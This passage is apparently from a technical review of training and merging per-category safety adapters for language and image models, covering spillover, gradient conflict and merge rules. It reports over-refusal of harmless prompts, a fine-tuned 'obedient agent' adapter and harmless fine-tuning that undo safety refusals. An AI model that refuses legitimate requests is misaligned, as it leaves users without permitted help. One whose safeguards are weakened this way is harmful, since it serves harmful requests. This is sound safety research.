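Refusal is an even more uniform target than a cheerful picture, so spillover might be greater in a chat assistant. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide the closest cross-category measurements in *C-ΔΘ*. For each of five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual), they trained one copy of a model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply, then added the difference between their weights to the original model. Only a small set of weights, selected for their influence on refusal, could change. This produces a separate weight edit for each category, though not a LoRA.

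The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 76.2 per cent of hate prompts. The hate edit raised this to 86.2 per cent, and each of the other four edits raised it to at least 95 per cent. As with AlignGuard's self-harm adapter, the category's own edit was the weakest. However, the tests are small, and the results come from a single training run. The hate set seems to have 80 prompts, so the gap between the hate and crime edits is about seven answers.

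Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the spillover to refusal mechanisms that the categories share. They measured the overlap between the parts of the network selected for each pair of categories by dividing the number of parts in both selections by the number in either. The average was 0.571, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of the same size, a fifth of the eligible parts. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because they looked for parts that separate refusing from complying and used the same stock phrases for every category.

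A refusal adapter can achieve perfect spillover by refusing everything. Kasliwal and colleagues also trained ordinary LoRAs of rank 32 on about 700 harmful prompts from one category, each paired with a refusal, which is close to what the company's teams might do. Across six models and five categories, the adapters refused 93 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts but also 18.6 to 99.2 per cent of harmless ones. The training data contained no harmless prompts, so the adapters were not trained to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. A competent team would include some. But even among the more careful weight edits, the hate edit spilled over least and also refused the fewest harmless prompts (1.0 per cent, compared with 2.6 to 10.8 per cent for the others).

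Spillover looks more selective when the training penalises changes to harmless behaviour. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained LoRAs that push the activations for harmful responses at right angles to their original direction, while keeping the activations for harmless conversations close to where they were. They split the harmful data into six categories and trained a separate adapted model on each. Each model was strong in its own category. Its results in other categories depended on how close they were to its training data, and training on a broad category such as "harmful and illegal activities" carried over better than training on cybercrime. AlignGuard's table mostly lacks this pattern, which one would naively expect.

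Overlapping labels and indiscriminate refusal don't explain all of the spillover. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers in one category, after removing any prompt that also fitted the category they would test on. For example, they would exclude "write malware that steals personal data" from the malware prompts if the test was on privacy. They then set those weights to zero, no more than about one in 100,000 of the model's weights. Harmful output fell substantially in nearly all the other categories, even when the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. Different harms therefore depend on some of the same weights in these models. One drawback was that the pruned models also refused more harmless questions about finance.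 The study removed weights rather than training an adapter, but an adapter that happened to weaken the effect of those weights would reduce several harms at once.

### Gradient conflict

If training on one harm helps with others, that may be a reason to train a single adapter on all of them. The usual argument against joint training is that the categories can require conflicting changes to the shared weights.

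During training, each category has a loss, which measures how badly the adapter does on its examples. The gradient of that loss is a list with one number for each trained weight, showing how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Two categories i and j are in gradient conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative:

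gᵢ · gⱼ < 0

A small step that helps one category then hurts the other.

Suppose an adapter has only two trained weights. The gradient for violence is v = (4, 0) and the gradient for self-harm is s = (−1, 1). Their inner product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, so they conflict. Ordinary joint training adds them and steps against the sum, (3, 1), which the larger violence gradient dominates. The inner product of s with that sum is −3 + 1 = −2, so the step makes the adapter worse on self-harm.

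Ortho-LoRA, a method from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. When gᵢ and gⱼ conflict, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

where ‖gⱼ‖² is the inner product of gⱼ with itself. (The paper's displayed equation has ‖gᵢ‖² in the denominator, apparently a misprint, since its algorithm has the correct version.) In the example, ‖s‖² = 2, so the violence gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2). This is at right angles to s, so following it no longer hurts self-harm. The same correction to the self-harm gradient, using the original v, gives (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). The new sum is (2, 3). Its inner product is 8 with v and 1 with s, so a small enough step now improves both categories.

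Ortho-LoRA makes this correction separately for the thin matrices A and B. Two categories might need compatible changes to A, which picks out features of the input, but conflicting changes to B, which determines how those features affect the output. Correcting the matrices separately preserves the compatible changes to A. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the corrections, so the method shuffles the order at every step.

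Yang and colleagues tested Ortho-LoRA on three general language tasks rather than on safety. They used RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a film review is positive. Three separate rank-8 LoRAs averaged 89.9. A single LoRA trained on all three tasks averaged 88.4, and Ortho-LoRA raised this to 89.6. That recovers 80 per cent of the loss from joint training, although Yang and colleagues report 95 per cent in the abstract. Ortho-LoRA took 1.4 times as long to train as the ordinary joint LoRA.

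The researchers argue that conflicts are worse in a LoRA because a low rank leaves few directions in which to avoid them. Their results partly support this. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 improved ordinary joint training from 87.8 to 89.2 and reduced the benefit of Ortho-LoRA from 1.3 points to 0.7. But the joint adapter at rank 32 still scored 0.7 points less than the three separate rank-8 adapters, even though it has more trained weights than all three combined.

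Gradient conflict also explains less than it seems to. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found almost no correlation between the amount of conflict and how well jointly trained models generalised. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples. Attacks that had never worked before fine-tuning succeeded 83 per cent of the time when the examples were chosen at random, and 54.2 per cent of the time when they were the ones that conflicted least with safety. Conflict made the damage worse, but much of it occurred even when conflict was low.

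### One adapter for all seven categories

AlignGuard offers a direct test of joint training on harm categories. Liu and colleagues trained one LoRA on the data from all seven and compared it with the specialists:

| Test captions | Category's own adapter | One adapter for all |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Harassment | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Violence | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Self-harm | 0.25 | 0.22 |
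| Sexual | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shocking | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Illegal | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The paper reports an average of 0.16 for the joint adapter, but the adapter's seven scores average 0.196. Uneven category sizes can't plausibly explain the difference, because six of the seven scores are above 0.16 and none is below it. At 0.16, the joint adapter would have a better average across all seven categories than every single-category adapter except hate, but at the corrected average of 0.20, it is worse than five of the seven, including the illegal-activity adapter.

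Liu and colleagues report no gradients, so it is unclear whether the categories were in conflict. The joint adapter may instead have been too small or trained too briefly. If it had the same 2,000 training steps as each specialist, it saw each category about a seventh as often. Size does not seem to be the main problem, because merging the seven specialists into one adapter of the same rank brought the average down to 0.07. A rank-4 adapter can therefore do much better than the jointly trained one did. Conflict and too little training are the likelier causes, and a longer joint run would help to separate them.

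The steering experiments had a similar result. When Xiang and colleagues combined the keywords for all seven categories, the share of unsafe images on sexual prompts rose to 48.8 per cent, from 3.2 per cent with the sexual keywords alone. They found that the categories' directions partly cancelled each other out. Joint training seems to reduce performance much less among detectors, since the best guard model trained on all 15 GuardZoo categories came within half a point of RouteGuard's specialists.

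### When categories help and when they compete

Spillover is most likely to help when two categories call for the same response to similar inputs. Violence and stalking are a reasonable example, since threats, weapons and surveillance appear in both and the right answer is usually a refusal. Fraud and self-harm have less in common. If the fraud adapter greatly increases refusals of self-harm requests, the model may have become more inclined to refuse in general, and the company should test it on harmless questions about both subjects.

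Training on one category interferes with another when similar inputs call for different responses. Suppose the self-harm team wants the assistant to reply warmly and suggest a helpline, while the violence team wants a short refusal. A message from someone who threatens to hurt both himself and his brother belongs in both datasets. The self-harm examples make a sympathetic opening more likely and the violence examples make it less likely, so the gradients for the first few words would probably conflict. With detectors, the interference can be deliberate, since teaching RouteGuard's specialists to ignore one another's categories removes the benefit that training on one category can have for detecting another.

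We don't know how often this happens between real harm categories, because none of these studies compared the gradients of different categories. The closest measurement, from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), compares safety training as a whole with a customer's ordinary task. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 on clean data, so they were almost unrelated, and they opposed each other only when the customer's data contained harmful examples.

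Training the adapters separately prevents gradient conflict, because each adapter's gradients come only from its own team's data. But the disagreement over the threatening message remains, and it affects the assistant's reply as soon as the company turns on both adapters.

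## What happens when adapters are merged into one

Conflicts between separately trained adapters don't take effect until the adapters are merged into one set of weights. The damage depends on how strongly each adapter affects inputs outside its own harm category and on the arithmetic used to combine the adapters.

Adding up separately trained weights can produce a working model when the models share a base. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in one region of low loss, so a point between two of them usually has a low loss too. The shared base also keeps features in the same places. Two networks trained from scratch might store the same feature in different neurons, so averaging them would blend unrelated features.

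For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss of the averaged model ≤ mean of the two losses + (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the last term tends to be small. The bound promises less for safety than for general language ability, though, because a violence adapter may do little about fraud. Even if the last term were zero, the bound would guarantee only that the merged model's loss on fraud is no higher than the midpoint between the two adapters' losses, which could be far above the fraud adapter's own.

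### How small disturbances add up

Suppose a layer has the weight matrix W₀ and adapter i adds ΔWᵢ = BᵢAᵢ, with its scaling factor included. Matrix multiplication is linear, so for an activation h the merged layer computes

W₀h + ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h + … + ΔW_N h

On a request from category k, the layer with only adapter k would have computed W₀h + ΔWₖh. The other adapters therefore disturb it by exactly the sum of their own products with h. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, which gives the bound in an appendix to *Palette*:

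disturbance to category k ≤ Σ εᵢ(h), over all adapters i other than k

Here εᵢ(h) = ‖ΔWᵢh‖ is adapter i's off-target residual on that input. For an input outside every category, such as a harmless question, the sum includes all N adapters.

Suppose a system has seven adapters, and the model refuses a request when its activation along a single direction reaches zero. On one fraudulent request, the base model's activation is −1, so it complies. The fraud adapter alone adds 2.5, which raises the activation to 1.5, and the model refuses with a margin of 1.5. If each of the other six adapters has a residual of 0.3 towards compliance, each removes only a fifth of that margin. Together they subtract 1.8, which lowers the activation to −0.3, and the model complies.

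This is the worst case. If the six residuals were at right angles to one another, their combined length would be 0.3 × √6, or about 0.73, which is too short to cross the margin in any direction. *Z-Erase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, similarly explains that its separately trained LoRAs can merge without retraining because their updates stay roughly at right angles.

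Residuals can also push towards refusal, and they probably do when every adapter was trained to refuse. The merged model then still refuses the fraudulent request, but it may also refuse harmless questions. All seven residuals apply to a harmless question and can sum to 2.1, which is enough to turn a question that the base model would have answered at −1.5 into a refusal. Adding residuals can therefore cause either interference or over-refusal, depending on their direction.

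### Why the bound stops at one layer

The appendix limits this result to one linear map with a fixed input. In a real network, earlier adapted layers have already changed the input, and the nonlinear steps between layers can cause two changes to have a combined effect that neither has alone. Even within a single transformer block, if the adapters change several matrices, their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

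The bound also doesn't specify how large the residuals are. Training can make them small on an adapter's training examples, but a new request may produce a larger one.

*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a case where the effects of merged adapters didn't simply add. After merging, language models produced reasoning traces that had been latent, and the study found the conflict in the final layers. Reasoning traces aren't inherently harmful, but merging might similarly bring back a harmful answer that one adapter had suppressed.

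### Sum and average

The plainest merge rule is to add the updates at full strength. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSR-Merge*, write the sum as one larger adapter:

B₁A₁ + … + B_N A_N = [B₁ … B_N] × [A₁ ; … ; A_N]

Concatenation places the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices vertically, so seven adapters of rank 4 become one adapter of rank at most 28. Each adapter keeps its full effect on its own category and its full residual effect on all the others.

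Averaging divides the sum by N. Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, include an adjustable factor α:

W₀ + α · (ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N) / N

With α = 1 and seven adapters, averaging reduces each adapter to a seventh of its strength. In the fraud example, the six opposing residuals shrink from 1.8 to about 0.26, but the fraud adapter's push also shrinks, from 2.5 to about 0.36. The activation ends at −0.9, a worse result than summing the adapters gives.

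In task arithmetic, researchers multiply the sum of N adapters by a factor λ, often choosing a value between 1/N, which gives the average, and 1, which gives the sum. Because λ scales every adapter equally, it can't improve the ratio between one adapter's useful effect and the disturbance from the others. It can still help if some λ makes the useful effect large enough to cause a refusal while keeping the disturbance too small to affect harmless inputs.

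Averaging works much better when the adapters have learned partly the same thing. Suppose each adapter changes an activation by a shared part c plus its own part uᵢ. The average change is c plus the mean of the uᵢ, so the shared part keeps its full size regardless of the number of adapters. Summing N adapters multiplies the shared part by N, which may push activations far outside the range that occurred in training.

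### Averaging B and A separately

A developer who averages the thin matrices instead of their products gets a different result. For two adapters,

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

whereas averaging the products gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The separate average halves each adapter's remaining strength and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that nobody trained. If adapter 1 is for violence and adapter 2 for fraud, B₁A₂ picks out features of fraud and responds to them as if they were features of violence.

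In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, a rank-1 violence adapter might copy the first input to the first output, and a rank-1 fraud adapter might copy the second input to the second output. For the input (1, 0), which has only the violence feature, averaging the products of their thin matrices gives (½, 0). Averaging the thin matrices before multiplying them gives (¼, ¼), so half of the response goes to the fraud adapter's output.

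The problem grows with the number of adapters. Averaging the A and B matrices of seven adapters separately produces 49 products, 42 of them cross terms, and gives each adapter's own product a weight of 1/49. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of signs. Flipping the sign of every number in both A and B leaves BA unchanged, but averaging A and B with their flipped copies gives zero.

### TIES and DARE

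Two popular merge rules try to reduce collisions between individual entries of the updates. An entry has a sign conflict when one adapter would increase the corresponding weight and another would decrease it. The first rule, TIES, deals with these conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim each update by setting its smallest entries to zero.
2. For each position in the matrix, elect a sign by adding the remaining entries and seeing whether the total is positive or negative.
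3. Average only the entries that have the elected sign.

Suppose the violence, self-harm and fraud adapters have the entries 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 in the same position. A plain average gives 0.2. TIES might trim the 0.1, then elect the positive sign because 0.9 − 0.4 is positive, and keep 0.9. The merged entry would then contain the violence adapter's full change and none of the self-harm adapter's.

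An adapter with large entries will determine the sign in most of these conflicts, even if its category is no more important than the others. Resolving sign conflicts also doesn't remove residuals. Two adapters can have the same sign everywhere and still interfere with each other, because a change that helps with fraud may be unwanted on a question about self-harm.

DARE randomly sets each entry of an adapter's update to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, an entry of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, so its expected value is still 0.4. The merge then adds the resulting updates, which have fewer nonzero entries in the same positions than the originals did.

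However, the expected total and the expected residuals are the same as for the sum. DARE should therefore behave much like the plain rule it starts from, with some added noise. In language-model tests by Su and colleagues, adding DARE to task arithmetic changed the average score over ten tasks by only 0.1 points, down on one model and up on the other. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which restores safety to fine-tuned language models by merging selected layers, also found no significant difference between linear merging with and without DARE.

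### Co-Merge

Liu and colleagues designed Co-Merge for AlignGuard's seven image-safety adapters. It needs sample prompts, unlike the other merge rules:

1. Draw 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, divided equally among the categories.
2. Run every prompt through the model with each adapter in turn, and record how strongly each of the adapter's neurons responds, ignoring the sign.
3. For each neuron position and prompt, give a point to the adapter with the strongest response.
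4. In each position, copy the neuron from the adapter with the most points.

If the hate adapter responds most strongly at a given position on 48 of 100 prompts, the violence adapter on 30, and the other five on the remaining 22, the merged adapter takes the hate adapter's neuron at full strength and nothing from the others at that position. The merged adapter therefore stays the same size as each original, and the neurons it keeps are not scaled down merely because there are seven adapters.

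Co-Merge assumes that different harms depend on different neurons, so each adapter should be selected where it matters. This is hard to reconcile with the large spillover among these adapters, which suggests that their functions overlap considerably. The rule also favors strong responses whether or not they are useful, so an adapter with large weights could be selected at positions on prompts from every category.

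It is also unclear how well Co-Merge avoids cross terms, because Liu and colleagues describe a LoRA simply as a small network of neurons, which can be read in two ways. If a neuron is one row of A and the matching column of B, copying it keeps a trained pair together. If the rule instead chooses outputs of A and outputs of B separately, it can create cross terms by connecting one adapter's A to another's B.

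### Merge rules compared on seven safety adapters

Liu and colleagues compared Co-Merge with four other ways to combine the adapters. They again used harmful captions to measure the share of unsafe images. The other two measures use 3,000 ordinary captions. FID measures how far the images are from real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption (higher is better).

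| Merge rule | Unsafe share | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Git Re-Basin | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task vectors | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Average | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

This merging experiment used an image model, but it is the closest match to the three-team company's setup because the researchers trained each adapter separately on one harm category.

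Co-Merge gives the lowest unsafe share and beats each specialist on its own category, by margins ranging from 5 percentage points on hate to 18 on self-harm. Interference is therefore negative in all seven categories.

The same training and merging process also reduced the unsafe share on two other image models, from 0.51 to 0.12 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 on the larger SDXL. On SDXL, though, FID on ordinary captions rose from 68.90 to 75.20, a bigger loss of quality than on the original model.

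Some of Co-Merge's advantage may come from the merged adapter's strength, because choosing the most active neurons favours large responses. A stronger adapter can suppress more harm but also degrade ordinary images. When Liu and colleagues raised the rank of the adapters from 4 to 16, the unsafe share fell to 0.03 and FID worsened to 77.67. They didn't test whether strengthening a single-harm adapter, such as the one for hate, would give a similar improvement.

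The task-vector result seems to come from applying the adapters too strongly. A CLIP score of 4.80 means the images had almost nothing to do with their captions. If the seven adapters share a large component, adding them at full strength applies that component seven times. The remaining unsafe share of 0.25 is hard to interpret, since a detector trained on recognisable pictures may respond unpredictably to badly degraded ones.

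Averaging would keep that shared component at its normal strength, which could explain why it works so well here. Averaging reduces the unsafe share to 0.14, the same average as the best single adapter, and hardly affects ordinary images. Git Re-Basin rearranges neurons to line up corresponding features before averaging. Adapters with a common base should need little rearranging, and in this test the method did much worse than plain averaging.

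TIES comes close to Co-Merge on safety but loses almost five points of CLIP score. The comparison reports only one result per merging rule and doesn't show how results vary with merge strength, so the ranking might change with better settings. For example, summing the adapters at a third or half of full strength might give results between those of averaging and those of the full sum, which ruins the images.

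### When the adapters have little in common

Averaging does badly when each adapter has learned something different. Wei and colleagues trained ten LoRAs, each to draw one particular object, such as a specific dog or toy car, then merged between three and nine of them. They measured how closely a generated picture resembled photographs of the intended object. An unmerged adapter scored 0.74.

| Merge rule | 3 adapters | 9 adapters |
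|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| TIES | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| DARE | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SSR-Merge | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Knowledge about a dog and a toy car overlaps little, so averaging has little to preserve, and it comes last at both sizes. The contrast with AlignGuard fits the idea that averaging keeps what adapters share and weakens what is specific to each. A company should therefore be wary of averaging a self-harm adapter that offers sympathy and a helpline with two adapters that refuse curtly. The merged adapter might still tend not to answer but no longer offer the helpline.

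DARE's large advantage over the sum with three adapters is surprising because the two have the same expected update. The researchers may have scaled the merges differently, or dropping entries may help image models in a way that the expected update doesn't reflect.

SSR-Merge, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, reduces residuals directly. It stacks the thin matrices as in the sum, but puts a small square matrix R between them:

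[B₁ … B_N] × R × [A₁ ; … ; A_N]

With R equal to the identity matrix, this is the plain sum. The method instead chooses R by least squares, using one sample prompt per adapter, so that the merged update on each sample is as close as possible to the update its adapter would make alone. Under the plain sum, the error on a sample is exactly the sum of the other adapters' products that the residual bound describes. The developer can fold R into the B matrices afterwards, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

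The guarantee covers only one layer's output on the sampled inputs, and Wei and colleagues warn that the method may do worse when tasks overlap heavily in meaning, as harm categories often do. For example, the harassment and privacy adapters should both respond to a blackmail message, but a rule designed to reproduce one adapter alone would suppress the other's useful response.

Merging more adapters generally causes more interference. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports that when MACE, a method that fuses one LoRA per erased concept, erased 20 objects instead of 10, its domain-specific accuracy fell from 92.87 to 79.87 per cent. Erasing concepts in one domain, such as celebrities, also made the model worse at drawing objects. *DyME* (2025) criticises methods like MACE for fixing the whole set of erased concepts in advance, because interference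 can then grow even when a particular user needs only a few of them removed.

### Merging in language models

Merging language adapters can damage abilities the base model already had. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public LoRAs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering maths, code, general language tasks and medicine. None was a safety adapter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (school maths questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

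| Merge rule | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Sum | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| Sum at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 |

DARE again stays close to the sum. Halving the strength prevents almost all of the damage to maths and about two-thirds of the damage to code. However, the maths adapter's update was much larger than the other three, with a total size of 16.6 compared with 1.1 to 1.7. Halving the strength of all four therefore mostly weakened the maths adapter, which didn't improve GSM8K performance even when used alone.

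A safety team can't rely on that solution so easily. A merge scores well on these tests if it leaves the base model's abilities intact, which weak adapters tend to do. Half-strength safety adapters might also leave harmless answers intact, but they could let more harmful requests through, which this experiment doesn't measure.

Aharon and colleagues also found that many public adapters aren't fit to merge. They checked whether each adapter was trained for exactly the right base model and whether its update was large enough to matter. Only 6 of 80 randomly chosen LoRAs passed. In one test, the GSM8K score dropped by 9.2 points in one case and 21.7 in another, and nearly all of the difference came from a single adapter made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. A company that buys safety adapters could easily mistake such an error for interference between harm categories.

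TIES has had mixed effects on safety in language models. *SafeMERGE* found that it improved safety for Llama-2 fine-tuned on maths, with competitive results on the task. In the other experiments, TIES pushed performance back towards that of the original model and sometimes increased harmfulness. One possible reason is that TIES elects signs by magnitude, which favours the larger update, and this may not be the safer one.

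*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) compared rules for merging the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. No single rule preserved safety best in every harm category. Both studies concern the loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning, so neither tests whether a fraud adapter still works after it is merged with a violence adapter. Their results do show that choosing a merge rule by its average safety score alone is risky.

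### Six style-removal adapters

Removing several concepts at once can also damage similar concepts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) proposes HiRM, a method for making an image generator forget a concept, such as a painting style. HiRM changes only the first block of the text encoder (the part of the generator that interprets the caption) so that the encoder's final output no longer represents the concept.

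The researchers trained six LoRAs, each to remove one style, and merged them by simple averaging. The merged model did not produce the unwanted style 88.33 per cent of the time. It still drew unrelated content, such as animals and buildings, correctly 98.80 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on other painting styles, which it was supposed to keep, was only 65.56 per cent.

When HiRM removed one style at a time, its two versions achieved 95.50 and 96.20 per cent removal, and kept 89.31 and 92.67 per cent accuracy on other styles. Merging therefore seems to reduce removal by only 7 or 8 points, but accuracy on related styles by 24 to 27 points. In a safety system, the equivalent would be a set of adapters that still blocks most fraud but often refuses legitimate questions about banking.

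The residual bound doesn't predict such a large loss. Averaging six updates divides each residual by six, so in any one linear map the total can't exceed the largest residual of a single adapter. Something else must have caused the loss. Later blocks of the encoder might amplify a small change, or the researchers might have averaged B and A separately, which would create cross terms. Lee and colleagues blame the simplicity of averaging and expect learned weights or conflict-aware merging to do better.

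The comparison is also flawed because the single-style results come from training the first block directly, while the merged model uses LoRAs. Some of the loss might already have been in each LoRA before the merge. Testing the six adapters one at a time would show whether it was, and Aharon and colleagues recommend such tests for every merging experiment.

### A safety adapter merged with a task adapter

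The most direct language-model test of a merged safety adapter pairs it with an adapter that makes the model less safe. Gudipudi and colleagues trained a task adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat on 30 examples in which the model plays an "absolutely obedient agent". They trained the safety adapter on 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals, some blunt and others more conversational. The merged update was

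(1 − λ) · task update + λ · safety update

so that the two weights always added up to 1. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful prompts from 11 categories on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Weight of safety adapter, λ | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 2.0% |

Most of the improvement comes between 0.3 and 0.4. A sudden change like this would be expected if refusal depends on crossing a margin, but the rating method may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 often rated an answer as harmful if it opened with the obedient agent's introduction, even when the model then refused. Some of the apparent fall in harm could therefore come from the model dropping that introduction.

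At a weight of 0.4, the model also refused many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.3 a better balance, but at that setting nearly a third of the answers still received the highest harmfulness rating. Their over-refusal test is small and comes from XSTest, which also supplied training material for both adapters, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat unfamiliar harmless questions.

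The combined strength of the adapters also matters. When the researchers kept the task adapter at full strength and added increasing amounts of the safety adapter, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, declined. Making the weights add up to 1 avoided this decline. However, a λ of 0.4 then reduces the obedient task adapter to 60 per cent of its strength, which might make the model safer even without the safety adapter. Running the task adapter alone at 60 per cent would separate the two effects, but the study didn't do this.

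The experiment is most relevant to the three-team company if the company also installs ordinary task adapters. Its fraud and violence adapters both push the assistant towards refusal, at least on harmful requests, so they are less likely to cancel each other out. An adapter that teaches the assistant to follow every instruction could oppose all three safety adapters. Weights that keep harmful requests blocked might then make the assistant refuse more harmless ones.

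## Designing adapters to combine cleanly

Much of the damage from merging comes from adapters that change the model's activations on inputs outside their own category. Rather than rely on a merge rule to repair this afterwards, teams can try to prevent it during training. They can train each adapter to leave activations on other inputs unchanged, or force the adapters to work in different directions. While the model runs, they can also weaken adapters that duplicate one another.

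### Training an adapter to do nothing elsewhere

*Palette* uses adapters that relax refusals for authorised users, such as a vaccine researcher asking about a virus. Like safety adapters, they need to combine cleanly, so an adapter for hate speech shouldn't change how the model handles violence.

Each adapter modifies a single layer of the model. For a training prompt outside the adapter's domain, whether harmful or harmless, the loss is

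‖h′ − h‖²

where h is the layer's original output and h′ is its output with the adapter attached. This loss is zero only if the adapter has no effect on the output. For prompts inside the domain, the training target is a changed output instead, so the adapter has to learn where its domain ends. If it learns this well, its off-target residual is small, and so is the bound on how much it can disturb other adapters in a merge.

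The designers trained one adapter for each of five domains: violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal activity. They then merged five pairs by adding the weights. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the five pairs, in per cent. The "other domains" columns cover harmful requests that the model should still refuse, and the "authorised" columns cover requests that it should now answer.

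| Model | Other domains, no adapter | Other domains, one adapter | Other domains, two merged | Authorised, one adapter | Authorised, two merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.4 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 11.6 | 16.4 |

On the two Llama models, the merged adapters work as well in their authorised domains as they did alone, so there is no interference there on average. But merging them lowers refusals further in other domains. On Llama-3.1, one adapter lowers these refusals by 9 points and two lower them by about 18. On Llama-2, the drop grows from 5 points to 16. On the larger Qwen model, merging does little extra damage in other domains but slightly weakens the adapters' effects in the authorised ones.

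One pair did much worse than these averages. On Llama-3.1, the model refused 90.6 per cent of hate prompts with the disinformation adapter alone and 91.5 per cent with the sexual-content adapter alone, but only 68.9 per cent with both. If the two losses had added up, the figure would have been about 82 per cent. The pair's merged loss was also larger than the sum of the separate losses on violence and on illegal activity. In 11 of the 15 comparisons on this model, though, the merged loss was no larger than that sum. A tester who ran each adapter alone would have predicted the results for most pairs fairly well, but not for the worst one.

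Small residuals can have a large combined effect if a refusal depends on crossing a margin, which may be what happened here. The single-layer bound also doesn't cover adapters in different layers, such as the hate and disinformation adapters.

The evidence is closer to the three-team company's case than most, since these are category adapters on language models and nobody trained them jointly. But the tests cover only pairs, and they detect refusals by looking for stock phrases. Over-refusal is probably the bigger risk for real safety adapters, and *Palette* offers little evidence on it. On Llama-3.1, the average score on general knowledge and maths tests fell from 69.8 to between 67.8 and 68.8 for the merged pairs, but those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous.

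### Which outside examples matter

Training an adapter to ignore other categories requires examples of them. The company's fraud team may not have the violence team's data, and neither team has data for a category that the company will add next year. *Palette* tested how much missing examples matter by leaving one domain at a time out of the examples that an adapter should ignore.

When an adapter wasn't trained to preserve refusals in a distant domain, those refusals mostly stayed the same. Leaving out a related domain, however, caused leakage. For example, when the hate adapter was trained without disinformation prompts, the model became less reliable at refusing related requests.

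Including a few examples of the related domain may not be enough either. The designers normally train an adapter briefly, find the outside prompts it disturbs most, and use those in the full training run. When they chose the outside prompts for the hate adapter at random, refusals of disinformation fell from 85.7 to 63.2 per cent, while refusals of violence stayed at 97.6 per cent. In a separate test on specialist questions, a chemistry adapter lowered refusals of biology questions from 93.3 to 75.2 per cent but left refusals of cybersecurity questions almost unchanged.

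The fraud team could probably skip the violence team's data, but it would need near misses from categories such as privacy and harassment. Prompts in those categories are also the most likely to count as fraud, so the team would need multi-label data to avoid teaching its adapter to ignore real fraud.

More examples from other domains also make the adapter perform worse in its own. When *Palette* doubled the share of harmful prompts from other domains, correct refusals in those domains rose from 92.1 to 96.4 per cent, but the share of in-domain prompts that the adapter handled as intended fell from 89.6 to 83.9 per cent.

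### Making the restriction stricter

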